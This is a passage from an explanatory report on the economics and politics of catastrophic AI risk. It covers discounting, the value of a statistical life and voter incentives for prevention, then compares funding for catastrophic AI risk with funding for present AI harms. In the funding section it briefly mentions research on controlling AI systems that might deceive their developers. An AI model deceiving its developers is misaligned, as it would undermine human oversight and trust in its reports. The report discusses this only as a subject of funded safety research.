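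Being unsure of the probability is no reason to treat it as zero, though. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2% should usually plan as if it were 1%, because that is their chance of dying. A sceptic arguing against spending needs a reason to think the risk is tiny or that nobody knows how to reduce it. Not knowing how to reduce the risk is a stronger objection to a large budget than to a small one, since part of the small budget could pay for finding out what works.

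Another objection is that economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk and $10 million to avoid certain death. Most people don't have $10 million, and they would find it harder to give up the last half of their income than the first hundred dollars. So the amount they would pay must rise more slowly than the risk.

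Economists faced this problem during the pandemic. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* modelled changes in risk of nearly 1% in a single year, and lowered the value of a statistical life because it doesn't apply to such large changes. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* mentioned the same reason for using a lower figure, but kept $11.3 million per life because economists hadn't agreed on an alternative.

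For AI, the objection is more serious the more a programme reduces risk. EPA says its rules typically lower people's risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Removing a 1% risk spread evenly over ten years would be at that limit. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower each American's risk by only about 1 in 18,000 a year, well within the usual range. Jones's model partly allows for the problem, because in it giving up a dollar hurts more as consumption falls.

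It is also unclear how to extend the calculation to the rest of the world. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* warns that most of the research comes from rich countries. People with low incomes can pay less for safety, so a strict calculation would put a lower value on preventing their deaths. But every country would benefit if one of them prevented extinction. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

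### Discounting the future

So far the calculations have counted almost only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later, and how much that matters in a cost-benefit analysis depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years, discounted at a rate *r*, has a present value of

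*B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

| Years until a $1 billion benefit arrives | Present value at 2% | Present value at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820 million | $508 million |
| 20 | $673 million | $258 million |
| 100 | $138 million | $1.2 million |

The choice of discount rate changes the value by a factor of about 1.6 after ten years and 120 after a century. Discounting deaths at even 2% would make one death today count as much as more than 19,000 deaths 500 years from now.

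Whether this is absurd depends on the reason for discounting. Economists often split the rate into two parts, following a formula named after the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = ρ + η*g*

The second part, η*g*, concerns wealth. If incomes grow by *g* each year, later people will be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them. η measures how quickly the dollar loses importance as incomes rise. With growth of 2% and η equal to 1, this part adds 2% to the discount rate. It is a good reason to discount money but not lives, because death is no less bad for richer people. They will also pay more to stay alive, which is partly why the Department of Transportation's figure has risen. Raising the value of a life in step with future incomes largely cancels the discount for wealth.

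The first part, ρ, is pure time preference, which counts a benefit for less simply because it comes later. In 1928 Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit saw no more reason to discount a death for each year of delay than for each mile between the victim and the person who caused it. A small ρ can still make sense as an allowance for the chance that humanity won't survive to receive the benefit. Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year for this reason in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, while the economist William Nordhaus preferred 1.5%. A death a century away counts for 90% as much as a present one at Stern's rate and 23% as much at Nordhaus's.

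The best argument for pure time preference is that doing without it may demand too much. If every future generation counts fully, and there could be thousands, people alive today might have to give up most of what they have to make the future slightly safer. Kenneth Arrow argued in a 1999 essay that morality allows people to favour themselves and those close to them, and that a positive rate of time preference is a way to express this. Parfit's answer was that a limit on sacrifice should be stated directly, not built into a discount rate. A discount rate also gives less weight to future harms that would cost almost nothing to prevent, and the worry about excessive sacrifice doesn't justify that.

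Shulman and Thornley have a similar worry about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Longtermism implies that if the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in extinction risk. Voters would reject this, so Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They expect this to prevent nearly as much risk, because governments would already fund the most effective measures on that basis.

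They would still give weight to future people insofar as people alive today want to help them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to benefit later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. The median participant in Coleman and colleagues' study wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, which suggests that Americans might pay more than $5, though participants did not have to pay anything themselves.

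### Complaints from people who may never exist

Counting future people raises a problem that no discount rate can solve, because policies affect which people will exist. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they have children, and any large policy changes this for at least some couples. These changes spread, so after a century or two a different policy would have produced an entirely different population. Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

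Suppose a government neglects AI safety, and society slowly decays in the way Kasirzadeh describes. A woman born in 2150 has a hard life that is still worth living. If the government had been more careful, her parents would never have met, and somebody else would have lived in the better world. The neglect hasn't made her worse off, so it is hard to say what she can complain about. Most people still think the government did something wrong. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse.

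His principle doesn't cover extinction, which changes how many people live as well as who they are. A person who is never born has no life to compare and can't object. On a contractualist view, this seems to leave only the complaints of people who exist when the disaster happens. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in a 2017 paper that contractualists can condemn causing extinction for what it does to those people, but not for preventing later generations. Utilitarians who think that additional happy lives make the world better can also condemn it for preventing later generations, but they then face the extreme demands that worried Shulman and Thornley.

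In "Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People", Emma Curran questions whether future people's complaints would strengthen the case for prevention, even if such people had complaints. Spending today barely changes any particular far-future person's chance of being harmed, so each complaint is extremely weak beside that of someone who will probably die soon without help. People who reject adding complaints together can't offset this by citing trillions of future people. Her argument extends the case for rescuing Frick's trapped miner to the far future. It doesn't apply to those who accept adding complaints together, as anyone who uses the value of a statistical life must.

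### When the danger is near

If AI could cause a catastrophe within about ten years, most of these disputes matter much less. Nearly all potential victims are already alive, so the non-identity problem hardly arises. Shulman and Thornley calculate that people alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the years of American life saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035. Counting only those people lowers the value of their programme from $646 billion to $517 billion, which is still more than it costs. They used a discount rate of 7%, and a lower rate would raise the programme's value. A wrong guess about the programme's effectiveness could change the result far more than any choice of discount rate between 2% and 7%.

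Future people matter more when deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system at all. In earlier work summarised in his slides, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people would accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer was 33% if extra consumption kept giving them a good deal of satisfaction, and 2% or less if that satisfaction faded faster. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even the second group would accept a risk of around 25%, because dying from AI is no worse than dying from cancer for someone who cares only about staying alive.

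Later generations would see that bargain differently because, unlike the people who would die during a delay, they could still have the same cures if AI were developed more slowly. A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out future people can therefore support spending on safety and still favor a gamble that would not be worth taking if they were counted.

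## Why elected governments pay more for relief than for prevention

Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. One possible reason is that relief goes to people whom reporters can find and interview. Political scientists have other explanations that would hold even if voters cared equally about identified and statistical victims. Politicians may get no credit for prevention, or voters may suspect that it is wasteful. The companies that would pay for prevention may lobby harder than the people it protects, and legislatures may act only after a disaster.

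### Credit at elections

The spending figures come from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which tested whether voters reward each kind of spending. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. Healy and Malhotra combined federal spending records with results from about 3,100 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They checked whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when spending there was higher than usual, allowing for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote.

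Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per resident gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending gained the party no detectable votes.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
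2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase cost $6.7 million.
4. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle.

Adding savings in later cycles, assuming a 4% interest rate and projects that lose 6% of their value each year, brought the total to about $15. The margin of error is wide, with a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next project might save less if governments have already chosen the most urgent ones. But it counts only damage to property and crops, not deaths.

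It is less clear why voters ignored such a good investment. Healy and Malhotra called them myopic, but spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term also won no votes, so voters weren't just confused about which president to credit.

The form of the spending mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. These voters lived in the counties that received the money, so they may have been grateful for a cheque or pleased that their neighbours got one. That could explain the result without the identifiable victim effect. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward a grant to strengthen their own roofs.

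*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) lists several other studies in which voters rewarded relief or visible leadership in a crisis. But relief doesn't always win votes. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered news reports of the botched early response better than the money that came later.

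### What voters say they want

Election results can't show whether voters dislike prevention or just don't hear about it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would prioritise prevention over relief, while 20% would prioritise relief. A smaller survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, also found a strong preference for prevention.

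They also described a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other spending to fund more prevention or relief, or had refused to do so. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

People may support prevention more in surveys than when they vote, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes on disaster prevention. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 prevention proposals that state legislatures put on the ballot (82%), compared with 75% of all proposals from legislatures. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, and supporters timed some of the votes to follow a disaster. Still, the results don't suggest that voters care only about relief.

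These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's because respondents in the survey knew what the governor had done, whereas most people never hear that their county received money for flood planning. Politicians may also misjudge voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, which surveyed both groups, found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the legislators in that study wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

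Gilens and colleagues acknowledge that prevention lacks "identifiable, sympathetic, beneficiaries", yet their respondents preferred it to relief. If a preference for helping identified victims were the main reason governments neglect prevention, that preference should have appeared when respondents chose between the two.

### When spending looks suspicious

Another explanation is that voters want prevention but don't trust politicians who spend money on it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but don't know politicians' motives. The voters know that politicians spend less on prevention than would be best for voters, yet they re-elect these politicians at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more.

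A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen:

1. Of every 100 governors, 80 are honest and 20 take kickbacks from construction companies. Voters can't tell which kind they have, and a challenger has the same 20% chance of being corrupt.
2. A new levee is necessary in 30% of cases. The governor knows whether it is, but voters don't, and any flood would come after the election.
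3. Suppose honest governors built only necessary levees and corrupt ones always built. Then 24 honest governors and 20 corrupt ones would build. Anyone who built a levee would have a 45% chance of being corrupt, so voters would prefer the challenger.
4. An honest governor who expects this and wants another term doesn't build, even when the levee is necessary.
5. Now only corrupt governors would build, so building a levee would expose them. If they value their jobs more than the kickback, they stop too.
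6. Nobody builds. Voters learn nothing about the governor's honesty and have no reason to choose a challenger, who wouldn't build either.

The voters in this example know that 30% of places lack a levee they need. They don't underestimate floods or care less about anonymous victims, but no single voter or governor can fix the problem by acting differently. Voters are less suspicious of relief because everyone can see the flooded houses.

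Some experimental evidence suggests that suspicion of leaders can reduce spending on prevention. In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), players contributed real money to prevent simulated disasters after a leader who knew the cost reported it to them. They trusted the leader less, and paid less, when the leader could profit by exaggerating. However, Gilens and colleagues found that worries about corruption and waste were not among people's main reasons for preferring relief.

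Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, show that politicians can choose prevention even when voters can't tell whether it was necessary. In their model, politicians differ in competence but not in honesty, and a competent one knows the true probability of disaster, *p*. If she acts, there is a probability *y* that voters never find out whether a disaster was coming.

Suppose first that voters judge her only by results. If she acts, she keeps her job unless voters discover that there was no danger, so her chance of re-election is *y* + (1 − *y*)*p*. If she does nothing, she keeps it unless disaster strikes, so her chance is 1 − *p*. She should therefore act when

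*p* > (1 − *y*) ÷ (2 − *y*)

If voters always learn what would have happened without preventive action, the politician acts only when the risk is above 50%. If they learn it half the time, the threshold falls to a third, and if they never learn it, she acts on any risk. Voters who don't learn it give her the benefit of the doubt, because competent politicians act when the danger is greater. Voters' uncertainty about what would have happened therefore encourages prevention, perhaps too much of it.

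This changes if voters also consider what a politician's choice reveals about her competence. Incompetent politicians know only the average risk, so they make the same choice every time. If they always acted and competent politicians acted only when the risk was high, voters would see acting as a sign of incompetence. As a result, all politicians end up making the same choice, to act or not, whatever they know about the danger.

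Policymakers may also neglect a disaster because it is very rare. In Fox and Van Weelden's model, from *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, voters can't see a policymaker's ability or whether he took precautions, so they judge him by what happens. Preventing a catastrophe is in the voters' interest, but if the catastrophe is rare enough, he works on other things. If the chance of a catastrophe during his term is 1%, there is a 99% chance that voters will judge him on something else.

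### Who organises

Prevention often means regulation, which has opponents. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. Its benefits would total $3 billion, three times its cost. Any of the companies would gain by spending millions on lobbyists to stop it. Members of the public would get their $10 whether or not they wrote to a senator, so few would write.

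The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits, financial or otherwise, are concentrated on a few people or dispersed among many. This is separate from how concentrated the risk of death is. Disaster relief has concentrated benefits and dispersed costs, since farmers who lose a crop know exactly what they want from Congress while taxpayers barely notice the bill. Safety rules for an industry usually have dispersed benefits and concentrated costs, which makes them the hardest kind of policy to pass.

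Wilson thought such rules were possible because a campaigner can sometimes speak for the unorganised majority. His best-known example was Ralph Nader, whose criticism of unsafe cars helped bring about the American car safety law of 1966. The scandal over General Motors hiring private detectives to investigate Nader also helped.

The theory explains resistance to regulation better than it explains small budgets. A levee also has concentrated beneficiaries, including the contractors who build it and the landowners it protects, and they can lobby as well as farmers can. Olson also allowed that one member of a large group might care enough to pay for everyone. For example, a billionaire worried about AI could fund a campaign for safety rules even if no one else contributed.

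### After a disaster

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon, harmful events that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. Such an event moves a problem up the political agenda, but he found that it didn't guarantee a change in policy. A community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready for reducing future earthquake damage. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress responded to them mainly by discussing relief.

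Attention can also fade before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began building stronger flood defences, which it expected to complete in 1978. By the time Katrina struck, the completion date had slipped to 2008. According to Healy and Malhotra, 30% of the city's residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities in late 2006, but only 2% of its voters named flood protection as their top concern in mid-2008. The difference between the two questions probably exaggerates the fall.

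Katrina also influenced voters far away. In January 2005, before the hurricane, experts had called flooding in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb." In 2006, Californians approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Supporters mentioned Katrina in their ballot argument, and the measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would receive little direct benefit.

Politicians who keep working on prevention may lose votes. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019) found that hurricanes led to a lasting change in the policies members of Congress promoted, and that this change was associated with a loss of votes at the following elections. Most of the members who changed had safe seats, long experience or strong environmental records.

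Pandemics have led governments to write plans more reliably than to fund preparedness. A 2006 law required every American state to prepare a pandemic plan and submit it for federal approval (Cato Institute, 2022). But the main federal grants for state and local health emergency preparedness fell from about $940 million in 2002, after the September 11 and anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2020. By 2024 they had risen only to $735 million, less than half the 2002 level after inflation. These grants also cover other emergencies, and they exclude the far larger sums that Congress spent on fighting Covid-19.

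Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet the regular grants rose by only 9%, a smaller increase than a simple theory of focusing events implies. In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion programme to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress left most of it unfunded. A disaster may create an opportunity for prevention, but spending on the emergency can use up the money and public patience that prevention needs.

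### Prevention without a disaster

Governments have sometimes acted before anyone died. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978. Pressure to act increased in 1985, when scientists reported measurements showing an ozone hole over Antarctica, although nobody could name a person it had killed. Governments agreed to international limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

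Before 2000, companies and governments repaired computers that might have misread the year 2000 as 1900. The American federal government alone spent more than $8 billion. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary, partly because some countries that spent much less also had few problems.

In both cases, powerful organisations had their own reasons to cooperate. A bank with faulty computers would have lost customers, and DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, could hope to sell the substitutes. This fits Olson's theory, because the benefits of prevention were concentrated enough for somebody to want to pay for it. Engineers also knew roughly what they had to replace.

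A smaller American programme, Project Impact, made prevention visible to voters. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 percentage points in the counties with grants relative to other counties. Healy and Malhotra warn that something else about the counties could explain the difference. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Project Impact was credited with reducing the earthquake's damage.

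### What each explanation predicts for AI

Like the identifiable victim effect, all of these explanations suggest that governments will do too little about catastrophic AI risk, but they imply different remedies.

| Explanation | What would increase action on catastrophic AI risk | What would count against the identifiable victim effect |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians get no credit | Telling voters what a government has done | Voters reward known safety work that protects anonymous people |
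| Voters suspect waste | Evidence of the danger from people with nothing to gain | Trusted evidence raises support, while victims' stories do not |
| Opponents organise better | Rules that cost AI companies little, or well-funded campaigners | Costly rules fail even when they have named victims |
| Legislatures wait for disasters | A sudden AI disaster that people survive | A disaster with anonymous victims has as much effect as one with named victims |

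In Fox and Van Weelden's model, politicians have the least reason to prevent the rarest disasters, such as extinction. Extinction also can't serve as a focusing event, since nobody would be left to pass a law. A smaller AI disaster might serve as a warning, but only if people connected it to the risk of extinction. A wave of deepfakes, for example, would probably lead to rules about deepfakes rather than rules to prevent extinction.

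Fishman and Klunover's model is more encouraging. If a government restricted a dangerous AI system and no catastrophe followed, voters might never learn whether the system would have caused one. Politicians whom voters judge only by results would then have little to fear from acting. But restrictions also have visible downsides, such as lost jobs or slower medical research, and voters who suspected that officials or companies had exaggerated the danger could still punish the politicians who acted.

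Laws against deepfakes don't help us distinguish these explanations from the identifiable victim effect, because the victims have names but the people who make fake pornography also have no lobbyists. Rules that make chatbot companies pay for deaths are a better test, because they involve both identified victims and rich opponents. The opposite test is rules that impose heavy costs on AI companies to protect people nobody can name. If legislatures passed many such rules before any AI disaster, the preference for identified victims and the power of organised opponents would both be less decisive than proponents of those explanations think.

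## How money and concern are divided between catastrophic AI risk and present harms

Foundations now give much more to reduce catastrophic AI risk than to address the harms AI is already doing, at least counting only grants described as being about AI. The largest funder of work on catastrophic risk expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The largest programme for present harms has promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. If funders favoured identified victims, present harms would probably receive more money than catastrophic risk. The current division also doesn't match public opinion, since most people say they worry more about present harms.

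### Funders of work on catastrophic risk

The $1 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

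Money committed in one year may be paid over several. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their developers, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If both grants count in full towards 2026, they add about $138 million to that year's total. But if Coefficient pays in equal yearly instalments, the two organisations will receive only about $58 million in the first year.

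Manifund, a website that raises money for AI safety work, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table shows the six that expect to give the most in 2026. The figures for Coefficient come from Coefficient itself.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments, some lasting several years |
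| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An outside estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $200 million | A target that Longview has since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | A ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | About $100 million | A plan; it had mobilised over $60 million by August |
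| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $63 million | Recommended grants in its main round |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so its figure is largely their money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began as a way to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, about 86% of it for work on AI.

Manifund's estimates for all 13 funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2025 total includes $409 million for Coefficient, not $351 million, because Manifund also counts a second Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks.

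These totals count some dollars twice. The list includes both Coefficient and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient funds and that makes grants to people entering the field. It also includes Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expects to distribute about $45 million from several donors. Manifund thinks the overlap makes little difference. Leaving out BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund itself would lower the 2026 total by $64 million, or less than 4%.

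Adding up the funding that recipients report would be a worse method. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces commitments to one research group from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Adding that sum to the funders' own totals would count most of it twice.

Much of the money also depends on a few people. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, nearly as much as Tallinn did. He also gives through Coefficient. Mancur Olson's theory of collective action allows for such donors.

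Pledges distort the totals more than double counting does, and the OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case. This nonprofit owns a large stake in OpenAI. A tax filing valued its assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of its assets. Nearly all of that, $40.5 million, went to 208 community groups, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

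In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. By 1 November it had not published the recipients. Across all its programmes, it had approved over $750 million in grants by late September and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press figures that Manifund cites.

### Funders of work on present harms

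The main programme for present harms is Humanity AI, a $500 million commitment that ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced in 2025. The MacArthur Foundation lists the programme's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. The ten will spend the money partly through a pooled fund and partly through their own programmes, which makes it hard to check how much they have paid or how much they would have spent anyway.

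The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026. The total in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* combines $8 million for 12 organisations with $10 million set aside for future applicants. AI Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), two of the best-known critics of the AI industry, received $500,000 each. Another $3 million went to a project that will ask people in public libraries how they want their communities to use AI.

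If Humanity AI spends its money evenly over time, its annual spending will be about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Comparing only the $8 million with Coefficient's $1 billion would exaggerate the gap, because the ten foundations also make grants on their own.

Other programmes fall far short of closing the gap. Ten foundations, several of which later joined Humanity AI, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest in 2023. In November 2026 OpenAI itself promised $2 million for research on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's community fund is larger, at $50 million in 2026. But the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes it mostly as a way for local charities, arts groups and newsrooms to explore how AI could help their work.

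Foundation grants, however, are only a small part of what a society spends on present harms. A bank spends money on AI harms when it trains staff to recognise cloned voices, and so does a legal aid office when it represents someone whose benefits an algorithm cut off. Neither expense would appear in a list of AI grants. Such a list would also omit some spending that helps against catastrophe, since general spending on cybersecurity and pandemics would help against some AI disasters. The tenfold gap therefore covers only money for organisations that specialise in AI's risks.

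### Grants that fit neither side

Some programmes address both catastrophic risks and present harms. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, lists four areas of work: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, keeping AI models under human control, and AI's effects on young people. Someone who classified the programme by its name could count research on teenagers and chatbots as spending on catastrophic risk.

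The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a separate Fairness Track, which accounted for $8 million of its recommended grants in 2026. Atoosa Kasirzadeh helped choose the track's grants in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Under her accumulative hypothesis, a grant to reduce disinformation could reasonably be classed as addressing either catastrophic risk or present harms.

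"Security" is just as ambiguous. Humanity AI illustrates the word with driverless cars and automated lending decisions, while the British government uses it mainly for cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers from powerful models.

Reclassifying the doubtful grants would narrow the gap but not close it. If the OpenAI Foundation's entire $250 million and the whole Fairness Track went to present harms, along with $100 million from Humanity AI, work on those harms would receive about $360 million in 2026. Work on catastrophic risk would still receive about $1.6 billion, more than four times as much.

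### Public money

Governments spend far less than Coefficient on specialised AI safety bodies. The British AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release, has one of the larger budgets. The department responsible for it planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, about $161 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The government didn't say in the announcement how many years this money will cover. Spread evenly over the same four years, it would raise the institute's budget to £90 million a year.

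The same package included £165 million for using AI to detect and counter biological threats, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. Many voters already worry about AI's effect on jobs, but the research on it would receive £40 million over four years, about a quarter of the money for biosecurity.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes Congress as giving it "up to" $10 million for 2026, out of at least $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose whole budget was $1.85 billion. Coefficient expects to commit a hundred times CAISI's budget in 2026. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asked for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work the following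 year.

Both governments also pay to promote AI. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports that the national research funding agency will direct £1.6 billion to AI over four years. That is more than four times the AI Security Institute's planned budget, even if the institute gets all of the additional £120 million in those four years.

It isn't possible to say whether catastrophic AI risk gets less public money than present harms, because governments deal with present harms mainly through courts, police and regulators whose accounts don't separate cases that involve AI. For example, an employment tribunal funds a hearing about biased hiring software from the same budget as every other complaint. But in budgets set up specifically for AI's dangers, there is little sign that catastrophic risk gets less than present harms, and in Britain it may get most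 of the money.

AI companies' own spending on safety is even harder to count. Zaremba writes that they put "substantial resources" into making their models safe, but he doesn't give an amount. It would also be hard to separate safety work from ordinary product development, because making a chatbot follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

The amounts companies do announce are often for model credits or computing power rather than cash. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on AI safety and security. Computing power is useful to researchers, but may cost a company less to provide than the value it announces. A cash fund that several leading AI companies helped set up in 2023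 had just over $10 million, and by late 2026 it appeared to be winding down.

### Compared with investment and with the models

All of these sums are small compared with investment in AI. Stanford University's AI Index put 2024 corporate investment in AI at $252 billion. The $1.85 billion that Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026 is about 0.7% of that, and its share of 2026 investment is smaller because investment has grown since 2024.

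Whether this spending is also too little depends on the model used. Jones's figure of 1% of GDP a year, for the United States alone, is about 170 times the expected total. But the AI portion of Shulman and Thornley's programme comes to at most $1 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley wanted governments to pay for it, but philanthropists now seem to be committing that much without government money.

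More money might also be hard to spend well. Coefficient says that its main constraint is staff time, and that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. An organisation that received 170 times its present budget would first have to find people to hire.

The size of the philanthropic total doesn't show that donors in general care more about statistical victims. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient took up AI safety about ten years ago because "it's a low probability, but a really big outcome". He thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but might never win a majority vote. A funder with this policy looks for problems that other people neglect, so public indifference to catastrophe would be a reason for it to give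 more.

The balance could shift again if AI companies sell shares to the public. Smith cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to roughly $40 billion, about 20 times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. Nobody knows how much of it would go to AI safety, and Berger says he has "basically no idea" how much would pass through Coefficient.

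### The claim that catastrophe is a distraction

Some researchers who study the present harms of AI think talk of catastrophe takes attention away from those harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru (founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute), the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it was dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and filling the internet with synthetic text and images.

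Critics of the focus on catastrophic AI risk argue that people can't worry about two things at once, and also that stories about rebellious machines hide who is responsible. If a company's software wrongly denies someone a loan, the company is responsible because it chose to use the software, and a regulator can order it to stop. Critics add that the stories flatter the industry, since a product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful. AI Now's 2025 report *Artificial Power* makes a related argument that companies use predictions of human-level AI to cut short ordinary debates about who benefits from the technology and who pays for it.

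The critics have made this case mostly in the press and in public statements. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as a formal argument so that they can assess its premises separately. In outline, anyone who wants less talk of catastrophe on these grounds has to believe that

1. talk of catastrophe attracts attention, money or expert time,
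2. some of this would otherwise have gone to present harms, and
3. it would have done more good there.

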